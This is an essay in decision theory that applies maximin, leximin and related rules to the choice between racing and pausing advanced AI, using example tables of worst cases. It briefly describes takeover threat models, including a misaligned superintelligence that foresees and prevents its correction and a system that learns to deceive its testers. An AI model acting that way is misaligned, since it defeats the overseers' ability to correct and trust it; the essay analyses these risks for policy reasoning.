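# Comparing worst cases when both building and pausing AI risk catastrophe

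## Building, pausing and their three worst cases

Maximin is the rule of choosing, under uncertainty, the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It appeals most when a mistake could be irreparable, as seems true of advanced AI (systems that outperform human experts at nearly every intellectual task). Some researchers argue that building such systems soon could lead to human extinction, and conclude that stopping is the cautious choice. But stopping has dangers too, because a rival may build an unsafe system anyway, or humanity may suffer another disaster that advanced AI would have prevented. Comparing worst cases is harder than it sounds if both building and pausing can end in what philosophers call an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

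### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, breaks a decision into three parts. Options are the things one can choose. States are the ways the world might be that are outside one's control. An outcome is what results from an option and a state together. Thoma's *Decision Theory* shows these parts in a table for someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The rows are the two options, living on the boat or staying in their home town, and the columns are the two states, a seaworthy boat or an unseaworthy one. Each cell holds an outcome, and Thoma gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is: 200 for a year on a seaworthy boat, 20 for a year with storm damage, and 100 for life as usual at home, whatever the boat's condition.

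If the would-be sailor thinks the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, she can use the standard method, expected utility, which weights each utility by its probability and adds them up. Sailing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against 100 for staying, so she should sail. If she has no idea how likely the boat is to hold, she faces a decision under ignorance. Peterson's *Decisions under ignorance* defines this narrowly as a decision in which the chooser knows her options and their possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to the states. She can still use maximin, which needs no probabilities. It compares the worst outcome of each option, 20 for sailing and 100 for staying, so by this rule she should stay. Because maximin ignores the best outcomes, she should stay even if the 200 were 200 million.

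*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) credits the maximin rule to a 1950 book by the statistician Abraham Wald. Its most famous user is the political philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing what place in society they would occupy. Rawls said that maximin is not a suitable guide in general. *Maximin rule of choice* (Mandle 2015) explains that such caution is reasonable in Rawls's imagined situation because the people choosing have no basis for probabilities, they care much more about securing certain basic interests than about further gains, and some of the principles on offer could leave those interests unprotected.

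A decision about advanced AI plausibly shares the first two features of Rawls's case, but it differs on the third. Rawls's choosers can reject the dangerous principles in favour of a safe one, whereas someone deciding about AI may have no safe option.

Some philosophers reject the idea of decision-making under ignorance. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign probabilities, even vague ones, and thinks maximin is a terrible rule. He imagines an offer of a million pounds unless a discarded plastic bag turns out to contain a red tetrahedron with certain letters on it in green ink, in which case one pays a penny instead. Maximin requires refusing the offer. This is a strong objection to maximin as a rule for every occasion, but the worst case is losing a penny, which is nowhere near meeting Rawls's conditions. The point about probabilities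 bears more directly on AI, where people do offer estimates, though these differ widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, runs his timing model on starting risks of AI catastrophe from 1% to 99%. Because there is so little agreement on the probabilities, it is worth finding out how much of the decision can be settled without them.

### Racing to a takeover

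Racing means developing advanced AI at full speed to stay ahead of rivals. The argument that racing ends in disaster starts with how AI systems are made. Developers train a system and then test how it behaves, rather than writing out its goals line by line. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the field is on course to build AI that far exceeds human ability, with little or no understanding of how it works and no robust way to steer it. Training may therefore produce misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend.

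In a weak system, that is a fault people can try to find and fix. A system that surpasses people at every strategically relevant activity could foresee the attempt and prevent it. If it then takes control from humanity permanently, that is a takeover, whether or not humans survive. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building such systems in the near term, and think extinction would probably follow.

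Speed matters partly because safety work takes time, and a racing developer has little to spare. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it might fall behind if it stopped for half a year of testing. Speed also shifts work from people to AI. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that by May the company's own model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. Once AI writes code faster than people can read it, human review becomes the bottleneck, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to do less of it. Anthropic accepts that the risk of humans losing control may grow if AI systems become able to design their own successors. A flaw in one generation could pass into the next before anybody noticed it.

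Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn of this danger most forcefully. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an enforced global ban, and Bostrom describes them as treating the arrival of superintelligent AI as almost certain doom. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The argument is weak where it moves from "nobody knows how to steer these systems yet" to "nobody will learn in time at racing speed". Someone can accept the first claim, which describes the present, and still be quite unsure of the second, which is a forecast. Bostrom also points out that humans might survive a misaligned superintelligence. Survival affects how bad a takeover would be, but a permanent takeover would very likely count as an existential catastrophe even with survivors.

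### A rival's unsafe AI

In one worst case, a developer or country takes the warning seriously and pauses, but its competitors continue because they disagree about the danger or show less restraint. They keep their computing power and staff, and may well hire some of the pauser's staff. Eventually one of them overtakes the pauser. It has spent less on safety, and nobody can make it use what the pauser has learned in the meantime. It builds a misaligned system that takes over worldwide, and everyone loses control, including the people who paused.

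Even campaigners for a pause accept this sequence. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* warns that if a pause is only national, the first human-level AI may come from a non-cooperative actor. The group describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gains by carrying on, while the risk falls on all of them. Bostrom adds that work could go underground or move to less scrupulous developers. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in not stopping alone, also says that a slowdown that lets the least cautious catch up could leave everyone less safe.

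The sequence depends on the rival being close enough to catch up before the pause ends. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a frontrunner uses part of its lead for extra precautions and resumes while still ahead, partly because such a pause ends by itself once a competitor draws level. But a lead of a few months leaves little time for precautions.

It also matters whether the pauser would have built a safer system than its rival. If its own hurried system would have been misaligned too, pausing changes who causes the takeover and perhaps when. If its system would have been safe and the rival's is not, pausing turns a good future into a catastrophe. Advocates of racing need something like the second case to be true, but they do not always argue for it, because much of their concern is about defeat by a rival country rather than by misaligned AI. Barnett and Scher describe a "US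 National Project", based on ideas from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, in which the US government races to gain unilateral control over AI development worldwide. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from March 2026, the opponent of a pause worries that China would use its lead to take away Americans' rights and freedoms.

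If the rival's AI obeyed it, the rival could dominate everyone else. That might amount to an existential catastrophe if it were global and permanent, and Barnett and Scher list authoritarian lock-in among the risks to avoid, separately from loss of control. Here we are concerned with the catastrophe in which the rival loses control of its AI as well.

### The disaster that advanced AI would have prevented

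A pause could also end in catastrophe without a reckless rival. Bostrom starts from the premise that some existential risk is always present, even without advanced AI, and he expects it to rise as other powerful technologies mature. Aligned superintelligence could reduce that risk, for example by countering new biological weapons or helping governments avoid a war. A pause would delay that help. If an engineered pandemic broke out in the meantime, and only advanced AI could have produced the countermeasures in time, humanity would go extinct because of the delay. Here, "other extinction" means human extinction from any cause other than AI, including a pandemic like this one.

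A pause might also begin at a bad moment. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of the most advanced kind could spread the ability to make bioweapons, supply swarms of autonomous drones, and raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a major war. A world that paused there would face these new dangers without the defences against them. He compares the decision to a heart patient's choice about risky surgery, where the operation may be fatal but the danger of waiting grows a little each day. PauseAI accepts that too long a pause could expose humanity to existential risks that AI would have helped it avoid, and answers that a pause should come with clear conditions for ending it.

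How much weight this deserves depends on whether advanced AI would prevent such disasters. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about one version of the idea, investing heavily in defensive technology so that it outpaces attack. They argue that some technologies, above all biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against. If they are right, a pause gives up less protection than Bostrom supposes, though their argument concerns a world where many people hold powerful AI, and a superintelligence working for the defenders might do better. Such disasters are also not the main concern of Bostrom's paper, which takes the standpoint of people alive now and relies heavily on the 170,000 who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Those deaths count heavily against delay, but they are not an existential catastrophe, since humanity survives them, so they lower the value of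 pausing without changing its worst case.

### Pausing alone and halting together

All of this depends on the kind of stop. In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops while others can continue. In a verified halt, an agreement binds all capable developers to stop, and they can check one another's compliance.

Hardly anyone campaigns for a unilateral pause. In Astral Codex Ten's comic dialogue, the supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable agreement with China, while the opponent keeps attacking the idea of America stopping alone. PauseAI wants a treaty, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book, says a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement because some nations might not be convinced of the danger. Barnett and Scher propose first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional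 means to restrict dangerous AI work worldwide, and then using it for a halt that could last decades. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's view that one laboratory stopping by itself would change little except who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls that an extremely complex process of arms control.

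A successful, verified halt removes the danger from the rival but not from the pandemic. It may even make the pandemic danger worse, because no developer would be working on the AI that could stop it. Bostrom fears that a tightly enforced global ban could lead the world to abandon advanced AI permanently, while a loosely enforced one would leave development to covert programmes and to the states that refused to join. The two kinds of ban therefore have different worst cases, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

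Even so, it makes sense to begin with the unilateral pause, because a single developer or government can choose it today. A verified halt requires others to agree, so a single party can only try to bring it about and must still decide whether to keep building during the negotiations.

### The example table

The table below describes that decision for a single developer, who can choose Race or Pause (a unilateral pause). Scores run from 0 for any existential catastrophe to 100 for the best outcome.

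| Option | S1: alignment works even at racing speed | S2: alignment fails at racing speed but would work after a pause, and no rival overtakes | S3: alignment fails, and a rival builds unsafe AI if the developer pauses | S4: alignment works, but a pandemic that only advanced AI could stop arrives during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Pause | 70 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

"Alignment works" means that the system pursues the goals its developers intended. In S1 the pause is unnecessary, and it scores 70 rather than 100 because it delays the good future. Supporters of a pause have S2 in mind, where racing leads to a takeover and pausing leads to safe AI after some delay. In S3 both options end in a takeover, by the developer's own system if it races and by the rival's if it pauses. In S4 a developer that races has advanced AI ready when the pandemic arrives, and loses only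 10 points for the harm done before the AI stops the pandemic. If the developer pauses, it doesn't have that AI, and everyone dies.

A state has to lie outside the chooser's control, but a rival's behaviour may well depend on what the developer does. The table therefore includes the rival's disposition in the state. In S3, the rival would build unsafe AI if given the chance, and the developer's decision determines only whether it gets that chance. S4 has a similar hidden assumption. Other developers can continue during a unilateral pause, so the pandemic is fatal only if none of them finishes in time either. That is easiest to imagine if the developer that paused was far ahead.

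Strictly, the states in such a table should cover every possibility, and these four do not. Alignment might fail even after a long pause with no rival, and both options would then score 0, as in S3. The developer might also succeed while racing when its careless rival would fail, which is the case that advocates of racing most need. The scores would then be much like those in S4, high for Race and 0 for Pause. Thoma reports that the decision theorist Leonard Savage called a table with every relevant detail a "grand world" problem. People in practice work with small ones, which are good enough if there is reason to think the full version would give the same answer.

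How finely one divides the states can also affect the result. Splitting S2 into two identical columns would not change maximin's ranking, because each option's worst score would stay the same. But Gustafsson proves that any rule satisfying four other plausible conditions on rational choice must sometimes change its ranking when a state is split into duplicates.

The numbers illustrate the rules and are not estimates. The table gives no probabilities for the columns, and S3 could be far more likely than S4 or the reverse, so the two zeros in each row do not show that racing and pausing are equally dangerous. Giving every existential catastrophe the same 0 is a contestable simplifying assumption, and it does not establish that a takeover and a fatal pandemic are equally bad.

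## Why maximin stalls when every option can end in catastrophe

Maximin compares the options in the example table by their lowest scores. Race scores 100, 0, 0 and 90, and Pause scores 70, 80, 0 and 0. Both have a lowest score of 0, so maximin gives the developer no reason to prefer either. Changing the other scores would not break the tie, because maximin doesn't use them.

The tie has two separate causes. The table gives different catastrophes the same score, and it includes a state, S3, in which both options lead to the same catastrophe.

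### Different catastrophes with the same score

Without S3, Race still has a 0 in S2, where the developer's own AI takes over, and Pause still has a 0 in S4, where a pandemic kills everyone. These very different events tie only because "existential catastrophe" is a coarse label that covers both. Anyone who thinks one is worse can give it a lower score, and maximin will then favour the option that avoids it.

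Coarse labels are common in writing about precaution. The reviewer of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that authors use fuzzy terms such as "catastrophe" without defining them, and asks how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. In *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, Clarke (2009) imagines two climate policies, one that might end in extreme warming and another in extreme famine, and allows that there may be no rational way to compare them.

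Being unable to compare the worst outcomes would be a different problem from a tie. Maximin doesn't need precise scores, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that it does need a ranking in which each outcome is better than, worse than or equal to every other. A small improvement to one of two exactly equal outcomes breaks the tie. But if someone cannot compare a takeover with a fatal pandemic, maximin cannot rank the options, and learning that the takeover would come a week later probably won't help.

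### The same catastrophe whatever one does

In S3 the developer faces a takeover whether it races or pauses. One such state is enough to produce a tie under maximin. Let u(a, s) be the score of option a in state s, and let m be the lowest score in the table. Suppose there is a state s* where u(a, s*) = m for every option a. No option can score below m, so every option's worst score is m and all the options tie, however many there are and whatever they score in other states.

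Because the options share the same worst outcome, maximin cannot rule out the bad ones. If a developer raced and also dismissed its entire safety staff, its worst outcome would still be 0, so maximin would rank that plan equal to both Race and Pause.

Finer scores break the tie only in some cases. Suppose a takeover scores 0 and extinction by pandemic scores 10. Race and Pause still tie, because both have a worst score of 0, Race in S2 and S3 and Pause in S3. If the two scores are reversed, Race's worst score is 10 and Pause's is 0, so maximin favours Race. S3 no longer forces a tie, because a takeover is no longer the worst outcome in the table. Ranking the two kinds of catastrophe can therefore make maximin favour Race but never Pause. This is partly because the table happens to have no state in which only racing leads to a fatal pandemic. Adding one would make the second scoring a tie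 too.

Small differences within S3 can also break the tie, though the results are odd. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which the authorities can either add iron acetate to a dying lake or do nothing. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake, whether the lake would recover anyway, or whether it will die regardless. The lake's death scores −12, and the treatment's harm to land animals scores −5. If the lake will die regardless, treating it scores −17 and doing nothing scores −12. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing, because of a side effect in the one case where nothing can save the lake. Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice. The same reasoning looks much less attractive with AI, because a trivial difference in S3, where takeover happens either way, would outweigh everything at stake in the other states. If the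 pause also wasted some money before the takeover, and so scored −1, maximin would favour Race. If racing brought the takeover forward by a year and scored −1 instead, maximin would favour Pause.

Maximin has no rule for deleting S3 on the grounds that the developer's choice makes no difference there. Deleting S3 would still leave the tie between S2 and S4. Leximin keeps S3 and breaks ties by comparing second-worst outcomes.

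If far-fetched states count, it is easy to find a worst outcome that all the options share. A large enough asteroid might kill everyone whatever anybody decides about AI or anything else. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends a restricted form of maximin, would consider only realistic outcomes, although Clarke notes that Gardiner admits to having no principled way of identifying them. This restriction would probably exclude the asteroid, but it is much less likely to exclude S3, since even campaigners for a pause take the danger from a reckless rival seriously. A verified halt would avoid the takeover in S3 but not the pandemic in S4, so its worst score would still be 0.

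### The charge that precaution forbids everything

An older objection to the precautionary principle, which is roughly "better safe than sorry", raises a similar difficulty. In its weak forms, the principle means only that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. A strong form requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that this strong form forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

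Regulation creates risks of its own. It may deprive people of a benefit, as when long trials protect patients from bad drugs but leave others to die waiting for good ones. It may replace one danger with another, as when a country bans nuclear power and burns more coal instead. Its cost may also make people poorer and therefore less healthy. Sunstein discusses a proposed limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives annually. On the estimates least favourable to regulation, spending that much could lead to about 30 deaths.

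S4 is like the delayed drug case, because the pause deprives people of AI that would have saved them. S3 is like the coal case, because the rival's AI replaces the developer's.

Neil Manson made a related charge in 2002. According to *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004), he found that every version of the principle specifies a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about what causes it, and a remedy. If the damage is a catastrophe and the required knowledge is a bare possibility, the result is what he called the "catastrophe principle". He compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible stakes in the afterlife are so high. Critics of the wager answer that, for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe for that reason. Likewise, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. In Manson's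 example, which Clarke retells, deep cuts in American carbon emissions might cause a depression, then chaos, and finally a dictatorship.

In 2005, Clarke applied this objection to AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. People who wanted to restrict research in these fields because of possible catastrophes usually appealed to the precautionary principle. Clarke argued that no version of the principle can support significant restrictions without giving contradictory advice.

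Defenders of the principle reply that few people hold the version being criticized. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall objects that Sunstein lets any risk at all trigger the principle and assumes that the risks of acting and of not acting are typically about equal. Most versions apply only to severe dangers. This is a fair answer in the arsenic case, where nobody fears a catastrophe on either side. It helps less with AI, because takeover and extinction are as severe as dangers get and appear in both rows of the table. Randall's other point still has some force, since racing and pausing could both end in catastrophe without being equally likely to. But judging that one is more likely to do so requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities, and maximin doesn't use them.

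### A tie is not a contradiction

A strong precautionary principle applies to one action at a time and forbids any action that might end in catastrophe. Racing and pausing both might, so the developer must do neither. In the example table, not racing means pausing, so the developer must both pause and not pause, which makes Clarke's word "contradictory" accurate here.

The strong principle rules out every option in the table. Clarke himself pointed out in 2009 that a comparative rule avoids this paradox, and maximin is comparative. If Race and Pause have equally bad worst outcomes, maximin ranks them equally, and the developer may choose either.

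A developer who wanted advice might find a tie as useless as two conflicting prohibitions, but a tie leaves room for other reasons. The developer can add a second rule, consult whatever evidence it has about probabilities, or toss a coin, and still comply with maximin. Under two conflicting prohibitions, it would have to violate one. Some formal arguments also hold that precautionary rankings conflict with plausible conditions on rational choice, but those arguments depend on more than a tie.

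So the paralysis objection fails as a charge that maximin is incoherent, but it remains a serious complaint about maximin's usefulness. Clarke complains that maximin escapes the paradox only by applying to very few real decisions. Gardiner limits it to cases that meet Rawls's conditions, and the encyclopedia adds that the minimum it guarantees has to be acceptable. In the example table, that minimum is an existential catastrophe, so even maximin's defenders would not expect it to work there.

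### Applying precaution to the precautions

Considering one danger at a time makes the problem easy to overlook. The philosopher Per Sandin defends something close to this as a way of applying the precautionary principle. When a doctor gives antibiotics to a surgical patient, he says, the precaution is against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria belongs to a different context. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that nothing justifies ignoring a plausible and significant harm from the action one is considering. The same applies to AI. Pausing looks safe to someone thinking only of S2, as racing does to someone thinking only of S4.

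Steel tests the precaution by the same standard as the danger. He defines a version of the precautionary principle as a combination of a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended precaution. The version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it, and Steel prefers the cheapest precaution that passes this test. For example, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports his argument that climate change could be catastrophic for many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would cost only 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. A version that responds to catastrophes therefore supports the tax and, if Steel's figures are right, gives no reason to oppose it.

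Pausing AI does less well on this test. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, describes one of the versions Steel favours, which requires phasing out or significantly restricting an activity if a scientifically plausible mechanism connects it to a catastrophe. Such a mechanism arguably connects racing to a takeover, since hurried training may produce misaligned AI, so the obvious precaution is to pause. But if the mechanisms in S3 and S4 are plausible too, the same version also counts against pausing and therefore cannot justify it. Nor can it justify racing as a precaution against the pandemic. Steel accepts that the principle cannot justify an action if no version can consistently recommend it in a given situation, and he mentions preemptive war against Iraq in 2003 as a possible case.

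His approach does allow a stricter standard of evidence. Steel points out that a fixed threshold will not help if both dangers pass it, but perhaps only one would. A supporter of pausing might say there is good evidence that hurried training produces misaligned AI, and very little that a pandemic only advanced AI could stop will arrive during the pause. This would exclude S4. S3 is harder to exclude because the evidence against hurried training also applies to a hurried rival. The supporter would have to argue that no rival is close enough to catch up, or choose a precaution mild enough that none could.

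Steel's test depends on how well supported each danger is, so it turns part of the tie into a dispute about evidence, which people can at least investigate. Under maximin, that support matters only when deciding which states to include in the table. After that, a barely credible state counts as much as a likely one.

### Sunstein's limited defence of maximin

Sunstein says in *Maximin* (2020) that the maximin rule is generally a terrible idea for regulation because it will probably reduce well-being. But he thinks it may make sense under ignorance, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he suggests that AI may be such a case. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer.

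He recommends asking how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and how much one gives up by avoiding it. He borrows an example from Gardiner in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B, which seems sensible because choosing B avoids the bullet and gives up only $50. If B could also bring a bullet, maximin would no longer favour it, and the chooser might as well compare the money. Similarly, when two options have roughly equivalent downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside, Sunstein would choose that one. This is maximax, the rule of picking the option with the best possible outcome.

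By that rule the developer should race, since Race's best score is 100 and Pause's is 80. But Sunstein's condition probably does not hold. He warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. This is a strong objection to banning AI forever, but a pause that ends in safe AI mostly delays those gains. The loss from delay could be small or enormous, depending on how long the pause lasts and whose lives one counts. Either way, maximax would ignore S2, where pausing saves everyone.

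Sunstein nevertheless ends his essay by supporting strong protective measures against possible catastrophes, including those from AI, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He is willing to accept that society may take too many precautions as a result. This is reasonable when excessive caution wastes money or time, but in S4 it leads to everyone's death. Sunstein also warns that maximin runs into serious problems when removing one worst case creates new risks of unknown probability.

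## Leximin and breaking ties between catastrophic options

Leximin compares options by their worst outcomes, as maximin does, but if those are equal it compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, until a pair differs. Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, define it by sorting each option's scores from lowest to highest. Let a[1] be option a's lowest score, a[2] its second-lowest, and so on. Option a ranks above option b if, for some position k, a[k] > b[k] and a[i] = b[i] for every earlier position i. Two options tie only if their sorted lists are identical.

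In the example table, Race's scores become 0, 0, 90, 100 and Pause's become 0, 0, 70, 80. The lists first differ in the third position, where Race has 90 and Pause has 70. So by leximin the developer should race.

### From people to states

Leximin comes from social choice theory, which studies how to rank policies or institutions by how well off each person would be under them. The economist Amartya Sen defined it in 1970 while discussing Rawls's view that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. A society that follows leximin chooses the option that makes its worst-off person as well off as possible. If several options tie, it chooses among them by how well off the second-worst-off person would be, and so on. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, note that most readers interpret Rawls this way, although he gave priority to the total or average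 benefits of a broader disadvantaged group.

Much of the case for leximin rests on a judgement about disputes between two people. If two people disagree about two policies, everyone else is indifferent, and one of the two is worse off than the other under either policy, then perhaps society should side with the worse-off person. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a society that always settles such disputes by leximin must follow leximin in every other choice too. The judgement is a strong one because it ignores the size of the gains and losses, so raising one person from 0 to 1 justifies lowering the other from 100 to 2. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, call this an extremist form of equity, and point out that the worst-off person's interests also take priority over those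 of any number of better-off people.

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, extended these results to decisions under ignorance by treating each state as if it were a person. The mathematics still applies, but the moral argument doesn't. Someone left at 0 so that a neighbour can have 100 can complain of unfairness. States are not people who can be treated unfairly, and only one of them will turn out to be actual, so caring so much about the worst state needs a justification other than fairness. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called maximin for equity and maximin for uncertainty "two very different things" and defended the first without relying on the second.

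The number of people in a village also stays the same however one describes the village, whereas the number of states in a decision table depends on how its author divides up the possibilities.

### Splitting a state

S2 covers every way alignment could fail at racing speed but work after a pause. Someone might reasonably list two of these separately. In S2a, the system learns to deceive the people testing it. In S2b, it learns a goal that looks right during training but turns out to be wrong afterwards. The scores are the same in both.

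| Option | S1 | S2a | S2b | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Pause | 70 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Race's sorted scores are now 0, 0, 0, 90, 100 and Pause's are 0, 0, 70, 80, 80. They first differ in the third position, where Race has 0 and Pause has 70, so leximin favours Pause. The developer has only described one of the dangers in more detail. It has learned nothing new, and the world is no more dangerous than before.

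Splitting S3 instead would not change the result, because it adds a 0 to both rows. The lists would be 0, 0, 0, 90, 100 and 0, 0, 0, 70, 80, and Race would still win, by 90 to 70 in the fourth position.

More generally, suppose the table contains p versions of S2, r versions of S3 and q versions of S4. Race then has p + r zeros and Pause has q + r, so r cancels out. Leximin favours Pause if p is larger than q, and Race if q is larger or the two are equal. Race wins the tie because its lowest score above zero is 90, against 70 for Pause. Leximin therefore counts catastrophic states without weighting them by probability, so a freak accident adds as many zeros as the failure that most experts expect.

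The same complaint has long been made against the Laplace rule, which gives every state the same probability and then maximises expected utility. In the original table, Race averages 47.5 and Pause 37.5. After the split, the averages are 38 and 46, so the Laplace rule's ranking also reverses. Gustafsson reports that the economist Ken Binmore considers this sensitivity fatal to the Laplace rule. If so, leximin has no advantage here, even though it doesn't use probabilities.

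The reversal depends on giving a takeover and a fatal pandemic the same score. Suppose a takeover still scores 0 but extinction by pandemic scores 10. Race then has p + r zeros and Pause has only r, so leximin favours Pause however finely one divides the four states. Under maximin, these scores left a tie because of S3. If the pandemic is worse, scoring 0 against 10 for a takeover, leximin favours Race however finely one divides the states. So a developer that judged one catastrophe even slightly worse than the other would not need to worry about how the states are divided.

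### The axioms behind the dispute

Since the early 1950s, decision theorists have compared rules for choice under ignorance by the general conditions, or axioms, that each rule satisfies. The best-known early study, *Games Against Nature* (1951) by the mathematician John Milnor, treats the decision-maker as a player whose opponent is nature. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the approach slightly further back, to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who took his axioms from a discussion paper by Herman Chernoff. Three of these axioms matter most for leximin.

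- **Dominance.** If one option is at least as good as another in every state and better in at least one, it is the better option. Gustafsson lists Savage, Milnor, and Luce and Raiffa among the authors who use this condition. Maximin violates it, since it ranks ordinary racing equal to racing without safety staff, even if the latter would end in a takeover in all four states.
- **Independence.** States in which all the options have equally good outcomes should not affect the ranking. S3 is such a state. In social choice, the matching idea is that people who don't care which policy wins should not influence the result.
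- **Duplication.** Splitting a state into two copies should not affect the ranking. Maskin thinks this captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other condition. Someone who knows nothing about how likely the states are has no reason to think that two entries in a list cover more ground than one.

Maskin proved that leximin is the only rule that satisfies dominance, independence and several less controversial conditions. Under those conditions, the ranking must be complete and consistent, ignore the labels on the states, depend only on the order of the outcomes from worst to best, and not be thoroughly optimistic. The proof also assumes that there are enough different levels of outcome. Maximin becomes the only rule left if we drop independence, weaken dominance to cover only options that are better in every state, and add duplication and a continuity condition. A developer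 that likes leximin because it ignores S3 and respects dominance is therefore committed to the reversal described above.

It would be better to satisfy all of these conditions at once, but Gustafsson's proof, mentioned earlier, uses only three options to show that this is impossible.

| Option | X | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When only A and B are available, Y1 and Y2 can be treated as one state, Y. A then scores 2 in X and 1 in Y, while B scores 1 in X and 2 in Y. The options differ only in how the states are labelled, so they tie. By duplication, they still tie when Y is split into Y1 and Y2. C has the same scores as B with X and Y2 swapped, so B and C also tie. If ties are transitive, and comparing two options does not depend on whether a third is available, A must tie with C. But C is as good as A in X and Y2 and better in Y1, so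 by dominance C is better than A.

A rule can keep duplication and a consistent ranking if it satisfies only a weaker form of dominance. But such a rule can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes, according to a theorem of Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz that Maskin restates. In the example table these are 100 and 0 for Race, and 80 and 0 for Pause. No such rule can rank Pause above Race, even though pausing would save everyone in S2, because Race's best outcome is better and its worst is equally bad. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, by Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, reaches a similar result without using states, by comparing only the sets of possible consequences. Two natural axioms then leave only rules based on the extremes.

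The remaining possibility is to let ties be intransitive, so that A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, showed that rules unaffected by how the states are described can depend on which outcomes occur in which states only if they allow intransitive ties. Even then, everything other than the extreme outcomes has only a secondary influence.

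### The protective criterion

*Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion* (Barberà and Jackson, 1988) introduces the protective criterion, a rule that allows intransitive ties. The rule compares two options by deleting every state in which they score the same and applying maximin to the rest. Let D(a, b) be the set of states s where u(a, s) ≠ u(b, s). Then a is at least as good as b if a's lowest score in D(a, b) is at least as high as b's.

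This provides a reason for deleting S3, which maximin does not. Race and Pause still tie, though, because Race scores 0 in S2 and Pause scores 0 in S4. After S2 is split, Race has two zeros among the remaining states and Pause has one, but their lowest scores are still equal. Under the protective criterion, then, neither option is better in either version of the table.

Fortemps and Pirlot explain that leximin counts the states in which each option ends in catastrophe and favors the option with fewer, whereas the protective criterion depends on inclusion. It favors one option over another only if all of the first option's catastrophic states are also catastrophic for the second, and the second has at least one more. Race fails in S2 and S3, and Pause fails in S3 and S4. Neither set contains the other, so the protective criterion favors neither option. Racing without safety staff fails wherever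 ordinary racing does and in other states too, so the criterion rejects it.

The problem appears when there is a third option. Suppose the developer could bring about a verified halt that scores the same as Pause except in S3, where it scores 60 because no rival builds unsafe AI. The halt fails only in S4, so it is better than Pause. But it ties with Race, since Race avoids catastrophe in S4 and the halt avoids it in S2 and S3. Race therefore ties with both the halt and Pause, even though the halt is better than Pause. A developer that freely swapped tied options could exchange the halt for Race, then Race for Pause, and end up with a plan it considers worse than the halt.

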